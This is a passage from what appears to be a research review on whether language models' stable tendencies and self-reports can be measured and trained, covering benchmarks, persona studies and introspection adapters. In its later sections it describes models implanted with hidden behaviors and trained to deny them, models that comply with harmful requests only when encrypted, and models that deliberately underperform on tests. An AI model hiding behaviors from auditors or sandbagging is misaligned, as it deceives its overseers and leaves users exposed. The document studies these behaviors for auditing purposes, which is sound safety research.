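The best of this evidence comes from AgentHabit (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 86 everyday requests that an assistant could reasonably handle in many ways. Each of 18 models attempted each request three times, with web search, a tool for running code, and a simulated user who answered questions and asked for revisions. Models differ in how they handle such requests. For example, when asked how to limit a child's tablet use, a Claude model asked about the device, while a GPT model gave instructions for several devices at once.

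Another language model then labeled the 4,644 records on 23 axes, without information about which model had produced each record. For example, one axis covers whether the assistant asks the user questions only before its first answer, only afterward, both, or never. A model's profile is the share of its records with each label on each axis. Three people also labeled a small sample, and the labeling model agreed with their majority label 83.5% of the time.

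To test whether the profiles were stable, Song and colleagues built a model's profile from some of the tasks and looked for the closest match among profiles built from the rest. With 10% of the tasks, or about nine requests, the closest match was the same model 80.21% of the time and a model from the same family 98.90% of the time. With half the tasks, the figures were 89.86% and 100%. Guessing would find the right model less than 6% of the time, so these models have habits that show up on new tasks.

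But the result doesn't show that a habit is equally strong on every task. The splits were random, so both halves contained roughly the same mix of requests. A model that always asked questions on travel requests and never on cooking requests would ask about equally often in each half, so its profiles would match very well. The models also shared one system prompt, so the experiment can't show how a persona would affect the habits. A stricter test would build the profile from some kinds of request and check it on others.

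Song and colleagues tested how far an instruction could change each habit. They told two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to adopt, on each axis, the behavior the models had shown least often. The table gives the percentage of records with that behavior before and after the instruction.

| Requested behavior | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Using decorative symbols extensively | 16.5 → 98.4 | 3.2 → 96.5 |
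| Changing the guidance on next steps | 0.3 → 45.0 | 0.5 → 22.9 |
| Searching the web only after a first full answer | 4.3 → 37.2 | 4.7 → 28.3 |
| Handling missing information differently | 1.6 → 11.6 | 1.6 → 1.6 |
| Citing sources throughout the answer | 4.1 → 6.6 | 3.2 → 8.5 |
| Average of all 23 axes | 3.6 → 23.0 | 3.3 → 21.5 |

A Gemma model could accurately describe itself as seldom citing sources throughout an answer, even after an operator told it to cite them, but a claim that it seldom decorates its answers would become false as soon as an operator asked for decoration. Habits that changed easily in one model also tended to change easily in the other (a correlation of 0.909), so a developer may be able to reuse some of these results within a model family.

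Fine-tuning changed the habits even less. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on records from Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile differed most from its own. Gemma's similarity to Opus, where 1 means identical profiles, was 0.604 before training and 0.601 or 0.607 afterward, depending on the method. The trained models' similarity to the original Gemma stayed above 0.9. The experiment used one small model and a modest amount of training, but it suggests that developers who want to correct a habit instead of describing it may make slow progress.

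Models can still describe their stable habits inaccurately. Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each axis, repeating each question ten times. The option a model chose most often matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of axes, compared with 33.3% for random choice. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 34.8%. Song and colleagues didn't check whether a model could have scored as well by describing a typical assistant, so the gain over chance may not come from self-knowledge. For a short, accurate description of one of these habits, records of the model's behavior are a better source than its self-report.

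### Comparisons with other models

AgentHabit's requests all resemble ordinary conversation. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for stable tendencies in a much more varied collection of 345,667 published records of models working as agents. They analyzed a sample of 27,803 records covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that gives a model tools and instructions).

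Zhao and colleagues measured 318 features of each record, such as how often the agent planned or how many of its words expressed certainty, and kept a feature only if it passed three tests. First, a model's average on a task had to be about the same in two random halves of its runs. Second, models that scored high on one task had to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. Third, differences between models, rather than between runs of the same model, had to account for at least 10% of the variation. Only 79 features passed, and the researchers reduced these to six traits, which include being planful, talkative and energetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

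These thresholds are too low to support a general claim about how often a model does something. A feature could pass even if 90% of its variation came from differences between runs of the same model. The minimum correlation of 0.3 is not far above the 0.13 to 0.20 that Mischel and Peake found for conscientiousness in students. Before the tests, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each task and harness, so "planful" means that a model plans more than others would on the same task with the same software. A model could truthfully say that it plans more than most, but this wouldn't tell a user whether it will plan on a given task.

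Risk-taking shows the same pattern, with an exception. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models fly a drone, sort emergency patients by urgency and invest money. In each task the model read a series of cues, rated how risky the situation was, and then chose one of five actions from cautious to bold. The researchers could then separate boldness from misjudging the danger by comparing the actions that models chose at the same level of perceived risk.

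Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues treat it as an isolated exception, but with Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two was only 0.33, which could easily be chance. One exception in six also matters to a developer who has to describe a particular model, because that model might be the exception. Ranking the models by how sharply their choices changed as the perceived risk rose gave no consistent order across tasks.

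Giving a model the same task several times can be a misleading way to check whether its tendencies are stable. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analyzed 9,191 attempts by older coding agents to fix software problems. They trained a program to predict success from 12 features of an attempt, such as how much searching and editing it involved, and calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction. They scored two attempts as similar if the same features contributed to their predictions in the same way, with 1 meaning identical.

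For an agent built on Llama 70B, the average similarity was 0.305 between attempts at the same problem but only 0.065 across different problems. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was about 0.8 in both cases. Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that the gap between the two agents may be due to the harness, and it largely disappeared when they compared the 12 features directly, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, someone who reran only one problem with the Llama agent would think it far more consistent across problems than it was.

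### Preferences that depend on the job

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' values stay the same across contexts, using over 1.2 million choices by five models. The models had to pick one of two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified. The prompts didn't include instructions to play a character.

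The first choices were between countries, on questions such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices made under each pair of jobs and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the job also made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10% and changing the sampling temperature in 5%. A robustness check that only rewords the prompt would therefore have missed most of the variation.

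The second set of choices covered 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, gaining or losing money and giving an AI more computing power. Their broad order hardly changed between jobs. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, so a statement such as "I put saving a life above receiving money" could be generally true. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of jobs. Estimated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, also varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest.

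Some of these changes matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none otherwise, so a developer who tested the model with no job specified would have missed this. Trhlik and colleagues also found that, for the 50 outcomes, the condition without a job was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit, rather than an average of the others. This is another reason to doubt that an empty prompt shows what a model is like by default.

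The experiment can't rule out that the models were guessing what each audience wanted to read. This possibility matters for a theory of what models value, but less for a self-report, because a reader of the essay sees the same choice either way.

### Steady answers that mean little

Many researchers have looked for stable traits by giving models personality questionnaires, usually ones that measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores change easily. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models the same questions in 250 different orders, with random sampling off. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a 5-point scale. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made its answers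 vary more.

In *PTCBENCH* (2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues gave four models and two agent frameworks a questionnaire before and after telling them that they were in a particular place or had gone through a life event such as a divorce. The scores were steady under neutral conditions but changed with the scenario. When GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell, it typically fell by about 2 points out of 60. In the agent framework AutoGen, running the same model, it fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places. The framework therefore affected the model's self-description, though the questionnaire doesn't measure whether the agent's work became less conscientious.

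Even perfectly steady answers may say nothing about the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated what a model says about itself from a habit of picking one end of the scale. A neuroticism scale has statements that a neurotic person would accept ("I worry about things") and statements that such a person would reject ("I keep my cool"). Let F be a model's average answer to the first kind, R its average answer to the second kind, and m the middle of the scale. Then

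trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire contained only statements like "I worry about things", the same model would seem reliably neurotic.

Meyer and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 56 models and compared their answers with those of about 21,000 people. A bias toward saying yes accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on the five traits, but only 9–16% of the variation between people. More capable models had less of this bias, though still more than people. If a developer asks a model ten times whether it is cautious and uses its repeated "yes" as the training label, the label may reflect only this bias. Also asking whether the model is reckless would reveal the problem.

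Models still have individual character. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how moral and how exciting they are, sampling each rating five times. After separating out the general agreement among models, each model's overall leaning and random noise, they found that 16.9% of the variation came from how particular models reacted to particular words. A model's unusual ratings on one quality also predicted its unusual ratings on others better than other models' ratings did. So each model has a real, recognizable pattern, but the pattern consists of differences from word to word, which a general description averages away. It is still unknown whether these patterns affect how the models behave.

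### Four behaviors in one conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues tested both stability and self-reports for four behaviors in eleven models. The test of risk-taking was a card game in which turning over more cards could bring larger gains or a penalty. For sycophancy, the model answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree and answered again. For honesty, it gave its confidence in factual answers and then reconsidered that confidence. The test of implicit bias measured how strongly the model associated social groups with stereotyped words.

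The questionnaires that worked best followed the theory of planned behavior, in which a person's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it. A typical item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." The Big Five version, "I see myself as someone who is cautious," covers far more than the behavior it is meant to predict. In people, Big Five traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behavior, while specific intentions correlate at about .47.

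The models showed an even larger gap. When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, the Big Five correlations for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were at most +0.07. Only 3 of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from the one expected. In an earlier experiment, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found significant links between traits and tasks about 24% of the time. Only 52% of these links were in the direction expected from people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

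Specific questions have another, less reassuring advantage within a conversation, because they can influence the behavior they are meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, so the questionnaire acted as a mild instruction. The table compares running the experiment within one conversation with running it in separate conversations. The first two columns show how well self-reports and behavior in one version matched those in the other, across 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. The last two show how well the self-reports predicted behavior.

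| Behavior | Self-report, one version vs the other | Behavior, one version vs the other | Self-report vs behavior, same conversation | Self-report vs behavior, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | +0.52 | +0.98 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Honesty | +0.81 | +0.45 | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Risk-taking | +0.23 | +0.41 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Sycophancy | +0.59 | −0.02 | +0.47 | −0.07 |

The models' descriptions of their own sycophancy were fairly steady, but their behavior wasn't. For Qwen3 235B, sycophancy with and without a preceding questionnaire had a correlation of −0.96 across settings, so the model deferred most after the questionnaire in the settings where it deferred least without one. If asking a model about deference changes how much it defers, a general statement about its deference is unlikely to be true.

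Other tests of sycophancy have given similar results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how sycophantic the models appeared.

A correlation of +0.98 means that the same settings produced more bias in both versions, but the amount of bias could still have differed. The settings were also much more alike than a companion app and a medical assistant are, and each task was short. So the table is stronger evidence that sycophancy is unstable than that implicit bias is the same everywhere.

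Self-reports predicted behavior in separate conversations for only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. But Haiku 4.5 did worst at describing its habits in AgentHabit. The two tests score self-reports differently, but the contrast suggests that a model's accuracy about one behavior is a poor predictor of its accuracy about others.

### What a persona changes

If a model's behavior varies because its prompt doesn't specify a character, giving it a detailed one might make it more consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues tried this with 30 personas that differed in background, occupation and personality. Self-reports became more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, with an average gain of 0.14 in the correlation.

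Self-reports that had failed to predict a model's behavior in separate conversations still failed to predict it. The link between self-reports and behavior weakened for honesty, from +0.53 to +0.38, and for sycophancy it moved only from −0.07 to +0.09, which is still compatible with zero. Han and colleagues had similarly found that models prompted to be agreeable described themselves as much more agreeable but were no more sycophantic.

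A well-written persona can make a model describe itself the same way every time without making the description any more accurate. This complicates the idea that an assistant has one character and should describe it. When a company sells an expert or companion persona, a consistent self-description may just make the error harder to notice.

Changing the network directly can have more effect than a persona prompt. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched a small model, with 8 billion parameters, for internal features linked to the Big Five personality traits. They wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait. The two reactions in each pair were to the same situation, but one showed much more of the trait. One feature was active for 347 of the highly conscientious reactions and only 31 of the others, and the gap remained after they reworded the text. Strengthening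 or weakening such features shifted the model's advice in the expected direction across a separate set of situations.

A general trait would need a feature that influences many situations. But the experiment shows what happens when researchers set the feature's strength themselves. In ordinary use, the prompt affects how active the feature is, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether its normal level is similar across system prompts or personas.

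### Deciding a new case

A general description is most likely to be true of behavior that depends little on what the user or operator says. Good candidates are working habits that instructions barely change and the broadest priorities, such as valuing lives over money. Implicit bias probably belongs here too, though it still needs testing in more varied settings. A comparison with other models can also be general if it has held up on several kinds of task and is worded as a comparison. A description needs to state conditions if it covers how a model responds to pressure, how it settles close trade-offs, or anything an operator routinely sets, such as style or whether the model admits to being an AI.

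When it is unclear whether a tendency stays the same across contexts, a developer can find out by measuring it in contexts that vary as much as real use does, including ones with personas and insistent users. Each test should take place in a fresh conversation, with no earlier question about the behavior. The developer then compares how much the rates vary across contexts with how much they would vary from sampling alone.

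Suppose there are ten contexts with 100 conversations in each, and the behavior occurs in 10% of conversations overall. Even if the true rate were the same everywhere, the measured rates would typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. If the measured spread is also about 3 points, the test has found no sign that context matters, and "rarely" is a fair description. If it is 12 points, most of it is real:

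0.12² − 0.03² = 0.0144 − 0.0009 = 0.0135

This is the variance between contexts, so reporting each context's rate would lower the expected Brier loss from 0.09 to about 0.077.

The developer should also look at the individual rates, because different patterns can produce the same 12-point spread. If nine contexts were at 6% and one at 46%, "rarely, except when I'm speaking as a companion" would be a nearly complete description. If the rates are scattered between 0% and 30% with no clear pattern, no short exception can describe them, and the model should give the rate for the context it is in.

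Finally, the developer can check whether the description will hold in untested contexts by leaving out one of the ten contexts at a time, writing the description from the other nine, and comparing it with the rate in the one left out. Splitting the conversations at random would make the test much too easy, because both halves would contain every context. If Sun and colleagues had described Grok 4 from its choices about patients and money, the drone task would have shown that the description was wrong.

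## Training on tendencies that were put in deliberately

Leaving contexts out one at a time takes many conversations, and the developer still has to put the result into words. Researchers often avoid this by choosing a tendency, writing its description, and then fine-tuning a model until it behaves that way, so they have the ground truth before anyone asks the model about itself.

Another advantage of implanting a tendency is that, if it is arbitrary enough, general knowledge of assistants won't help a model describe it. This matters because Blandfort and Pawar found that most self-reports would fit other assistants about equally well. Researchers can also give many models different tendencies, so that the same question has a different right answer for each.

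But the method assumes that fine-tuning produced the described tendency and little else. It is useful for assistants only if models that learn to report implanted tendencies can also report tendencies that nobody planned.

### Shopping for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the preferences of 100 imaginary shoppers with names such as Macbeth and Thor. Each shopper made one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between two condos, which differed in five attributes, including ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He chose whichever condo had the higher score:

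score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

Here ω is the weight of an attribute and x is its value, scaled to make the attributes comparable. The models were trained on 50 choices by each shopper and were never given the weights.

Fine-tuning is imperfect, so the researchers then estimated which weights the models had actually learned. They had each model make 50 new choices per shopper and fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of choosing option A over option B to the differences between them. If dᵢ is the difference in attribute i, divided by that attribute's range, the regression assumes that

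log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

and looks for values of β that make the observed choices probable. Suppose two condos differ only in ceiling height, by half the possible range, so that d is 0.5. If a model picks the higher ceiling 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1, and the weight β must be about 2. In practice all five attributes differ at once, and the regression estimates their weights together from many pairs. A model that followed its weights perfectly would fit better and better as the estimates grew, so the researchers also told the regression to treat very large weights as improbable.

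The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for a given shopper. These reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

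Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the shoppers, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. Finally, they trained on reports for all 100 shoppers and tested on 100 new ones whose choices the models had not been trained to make, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights inferred from their choices.

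| Choices the model described | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-4o mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers with implanted weights | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| New shoppers, no implanted weights | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that researchers have found for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

Each report is conditional by design, covering one shopper and one kind of purchase. The question names both, so the model never has to infer which set of weights applies. The five weights are also more informative than a behavior rate, because they predict the choice between any two condos.

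The second row of the table matters more to developers but is harder to interpret. Jean Valjean's taste in cereal was not randomized, so the models' choices for him probably followed common sense, which another model could guess. Plunkett and colleagues compared each model with itself before the training, so another model's reports might have fitted the choices equally well. Part of the gain may come from learning to express ordinary assumptions on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers take no position on whether the models introspect, and they tested only choices of this kind.

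The labels were also slightly wrong, because Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the intended weights rather than the somewhat different ones the models had learned. They chose the intended weights because the differences probably reflected common sense, and they didn't want the models to succeed by learning to report them. This was sensible for an experiment, but a developer who wanted the most accurate reports would have used the learned weights.

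### Habits that a model has but can't report

A model can acquire an implanted tendency well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the shopping experiment on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, training them only on choices. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to give accurate reports. After some tuning of the training settings, the choices of an early version of that model correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. In a later version, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

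Atkinson and colleagues also asked when an accurate report is grounded, meaning that whatever produces the behavior also produces the report. An ungrounded report could still be accurate, for instance if the model had learned about the behavior separately, but it might stay the same after the behavior changed. Whether reports are grounded therefore matters to a developer who keeps retraining a model.

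To look for grounding, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, which add weights to a network without changing the original ones. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new shopper's choices, but one was trained on top of the early version, whose reports were poor, and the other on top of the later version. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical. As a check, they switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

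This is fairly good evidence that accurate reports in this setting draw on the same weights as the choices. But the two groups overlap, so the score can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. The score also comes from adapters trained on simple preferences in one family of models.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, ran a small experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned a habit and became worse at naming it. Agarwal fine-tuned the model on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. When asked which ingredients it would use for a dish, the model left out all five in 4% of cases before training and about 90% after. Agarwal also asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On average it named 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.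 Mixing 20 correct self-descriptions into the training data didn't fix this. Larger models might well do better, as they did with the shoppers, but a developer can't assume that implanting a habit also teaches a model to report it.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained the ability to report habits separately from the habits themselves. They fine-tuned several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different implanted behavior. One mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, and another always recommended the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter meant to make any of these models describe its own behavior.

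The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. At each step the program picks several of the models, adds the same adapter to each, and asks each an open question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. It then updates only the adapter, to make each model more likely to give the known description of its tendency. Because the right answer differs between models, the adapter can't succeed by memorizing one answer and has to draw on what fine-tuning changed in each network.

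The second stage is meant to reduce invented answers. The researchers apply the adapter to models they held out of the first stage, collect its answers, and have another language model score each one from 1 to 10 against the true description. This scoring is possible only because someone wrote the true description. They pair an answer that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least 2 points lower, and they also pair the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. Direct preference optimization then makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

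Many of the labels name a trigger, for example "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." To make the behavior depend on the trigger, the researchers also trained each model that had one on 1,000 examples of normal behavior, half with a trigger that no model used and half with triggers from other models. These labels therefore give the condition for a behavior, but not a measured rate.

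Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, which some of them helped build. Its 56 models have hidden behaviors and were further trained not to admit them. An AI agent questions each model, may use one or more extra tools, and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. That makes the adapter useful to an auditor, but the 59% doesn't measure how often a user who asks one question would get a correct answer.

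The adapter was less reliable at reporting the conditions under which a tendency appears. Nine other models complied with harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted. Given five guesses, the method identified the compliance 57.8% of the time on average, but the reports never mentioned encryption, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the models also complied with unencrypted harmful requests. Two further models deliberately did badly on tests. The adapter typically had them claim that they would answer some kind of question incorrectly unless the user gave a password. It had apparently learned the form of a conditional report and filled in a condition from its own training examples.

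Unlike all these behaviors, an assistant's ordinary tendencies are already in the model when the adapter is trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested the effect of this with two AuditBench behaviors, one of which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models described the behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after the adapter's training, but in 8% and 10% when they were in the base model throughout. The rates were 0% without the adapter, so some of the skill carries over. But both behaviors were implanted, and a tendency that nobody designed may be harder to report. When the adapter was applied to the base model itself, the model often described behaviors from the adapter's training set that it didn't have.

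### When the written description is wrong

Fine-tuning doesn't always give a model the tendency described in its label, which is written in advance. Shenoy and colleagues kept every model in the training set regardless of how often it showed its intended behavior. Some models that were meant to have rare habits never showed them in testing, so their labels were false. In a check with smaller models, removing such cases made no clear difference to the adapter, possibly because an adapter can learn to report what a model was trained to do even if the model doesn't do it.

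Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in ways its trainers didn't intend. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a model to slip a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. The model then also gave dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned other sea-related topics. A self-description that mentioned only the fish recipes would be true, but it would leave out most of the danger.

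Kutsyk and Zieliński also ran an independent test of the introspection adapter on seven implanted behaviors in a 14-billion-parameter model. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers was correct. The hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases in response to a French cue, and 0.00 for one that switched to French in response to a secret code. Changing only the technical settings used to implant the first habit cut the adapter's hit rate from nearly perfect to almost zero. Where the adapter failed completely, at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other behavior.

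Their eighth model had no hidden quirk. It was trained on ordinary human-written answers, which slightly strengthened its existing tendency to be thorough. Without an adapter, the model mentioned thoroughness on 55% of the questions. With the introspection adapter, that fell to 36%, and most of the wrong answers were invented quirks. The adapter therefore made self-reports worse in the model whose tendency was closest to an ordinary one, though this is only one model and most assistants would call themselves thorough.

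Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behavior. Its average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter. The method is hard to apply to an assistant's habit of giving way, because no particular set of examples is known to have caused that habit.

### Tendencies without an author

The researchers first wrote a description of the habit they wanted to implant, which was that a model should add errors when asked to fix spelling, and based the fine-tuning on it. The models Yang and colleagues tested gave way far more often on personal choices than on easily checked facts, but nobody had written that tendency down in advance. A description of it has to be based on the measured rates, and whoever writes it has to choose which conditions to list and what counts as "often".

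Implanted tendencies may also be unusually easy for a model to report. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) taught models to take financial risks or write insecure code by adding the smallest possible adapter to a single layer. The risk-taking models described themselves as risk-seeking in every test answer, and the insecure-code models said they wrote insecure code in 85% of answers, about as often as models with far larger adapters. Adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity had nearly the same effect. Such a concentrated change may be easy for the rest of the network to detect, while a tendency that developed over the whole of training may leave nothing as easy to detect. The patterns for the two habits were unrelated, so there is little reason to expect that learning to report one would help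 with the other.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest another reason. A model can simulate a single answer, but no single computation produces a rate across many contexts, so training can probably only teach the model to recite that rate.

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) is the most direct comparison of deliberately added tendencies with ordinary ones. Models wrote descriptions of themselves, which the researchers put in the system prompts of other models. The researchers then measured whether this raised the agreement between the two models' choices on 110 questions, on a scale where 1 means identical choices. When the first model was following a written policy of about 150 words, its self-description raised agreement by 0.185, almost as much as the policy itself did (0.198). Descriptions of models' ordinary preferences produced no average gain at any length from 100 to 2,000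 words. Even when a model read its own description, its agreement with its usual choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918.

The second models could clearly follow a good description, so the problem was either what the first models wrote about their ordinary preferences or how little room there was to improve. Unrelated models already agreed at about 0.89, and Babu and colleagues note that the two conditions differed in this. The first model also had the policy in its prompt and could simply paraphrase it, so the result shows how much easier self-description is when the model has been given the answer.

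### Changes that nobody planned

The obvious next step is to train the same kind of adapter on changes that weren't implanted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, not necessarily for purposes related to safety. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can still weaken a model's refusals. The researchers sent each model and its original version 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. Another language model scored each response from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and the label depended on how far the fine-tuned model's average score in a category had moved from the original's.

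Yoshida and colleagues had no author's description to use, so they had to choose cut-offs. They labelled a change of less than 0.08 in either direction "largely unchanged", a rise of 0.08 to 0.60 "slightly riskier", and a larger rise "substantially riskier". Small categories are sensitive to these choices. Political persuasion has 20 prompts, so if two responses score one point higher, the average rises by 0.10 and the label changes from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier".

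They compared a standard introspection adapter with a new design that receives the changes made by fine-tuning as a separate input. They also tested a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a baseline that always gives the most common label from the training set. The table shows how often each correctly identified a change as safer, riskier or neither.

| Test | Model | Most common label | Classifier | Standard adapter | New adapter |
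|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuned models, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar fine-tuned models, new categories | Qwen3 14B | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New fine-tuned models, new categories | Qwen3 14B | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

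The reports were informative when either the fine-tuned model or the category was familiar, except that the standard adapter did no better than the fixed answer on new Gemma models. When both the model and the category were new, the standard adapter did worse than the fixed answer, by about 1 point on Qwen and 7 on Gemma. The new design beat the fixed answer by 8 points on Qwen and 1 on Gemma. A developer would learn little from these adapters about an untested kind of risk in an unfamiliar model, which is where a self-report would be most useful.

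Even a correct answer here describes only a change in behavior. From "I became slightly riskier on fraud," a developer can learn that fine-tuning did some damage, but not whether the model went from almost never helping with fraud to rarely helping, or from often helping to very often. A user would need to know how often the model helps with fraud now.

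## Training on measured behavior frequencies

A developer can measure how often a model helps with fraud by giving it fraudulent requests and counting how many it helps with. The developer can then use the measured frequency as a training label, even for a tendency that nobody planned.

The developer chooses a family of prompts, such as requests for feedback on a business plan. Software runs the model many times on these prompts, each time in a new conversation, and a judge decides whether each response shows a given behavior, such as excessive praise. The developer then fine-tunes the model to answer questions such as "Out of 100 requests like these, in how many would you overpraise the plan?" with the measured rate.

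### How far off the count can be

If the true rate is p and the developer takes n independent samples, the measured rate typically differs from p by the standard error:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true rate of 30% and 20 samples, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a label of 20% or 40% would be unsurprising. Reducing the error to 3 points takes about 230 samples.

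Rare behaviors are even harder to measure. If a model does something in 3% of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in a sample of 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who saw none and trained the model to say it never does this could be wrong about thousands of conversations a day in a popular product.

| Samples | Standard error at a true rate of 30% | Highest plausible rate after seeing no cases |
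|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 45% |
| 20 | 10 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.3% |

The last column gives the rate at which a run of zero cases would still happen 5% of the time.

Extra samples don't correct a judge's systematic mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 10% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. For a behavior with a true rate of 3%, the measured rate would approach 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 7.6%, as the developer ran more conversations.

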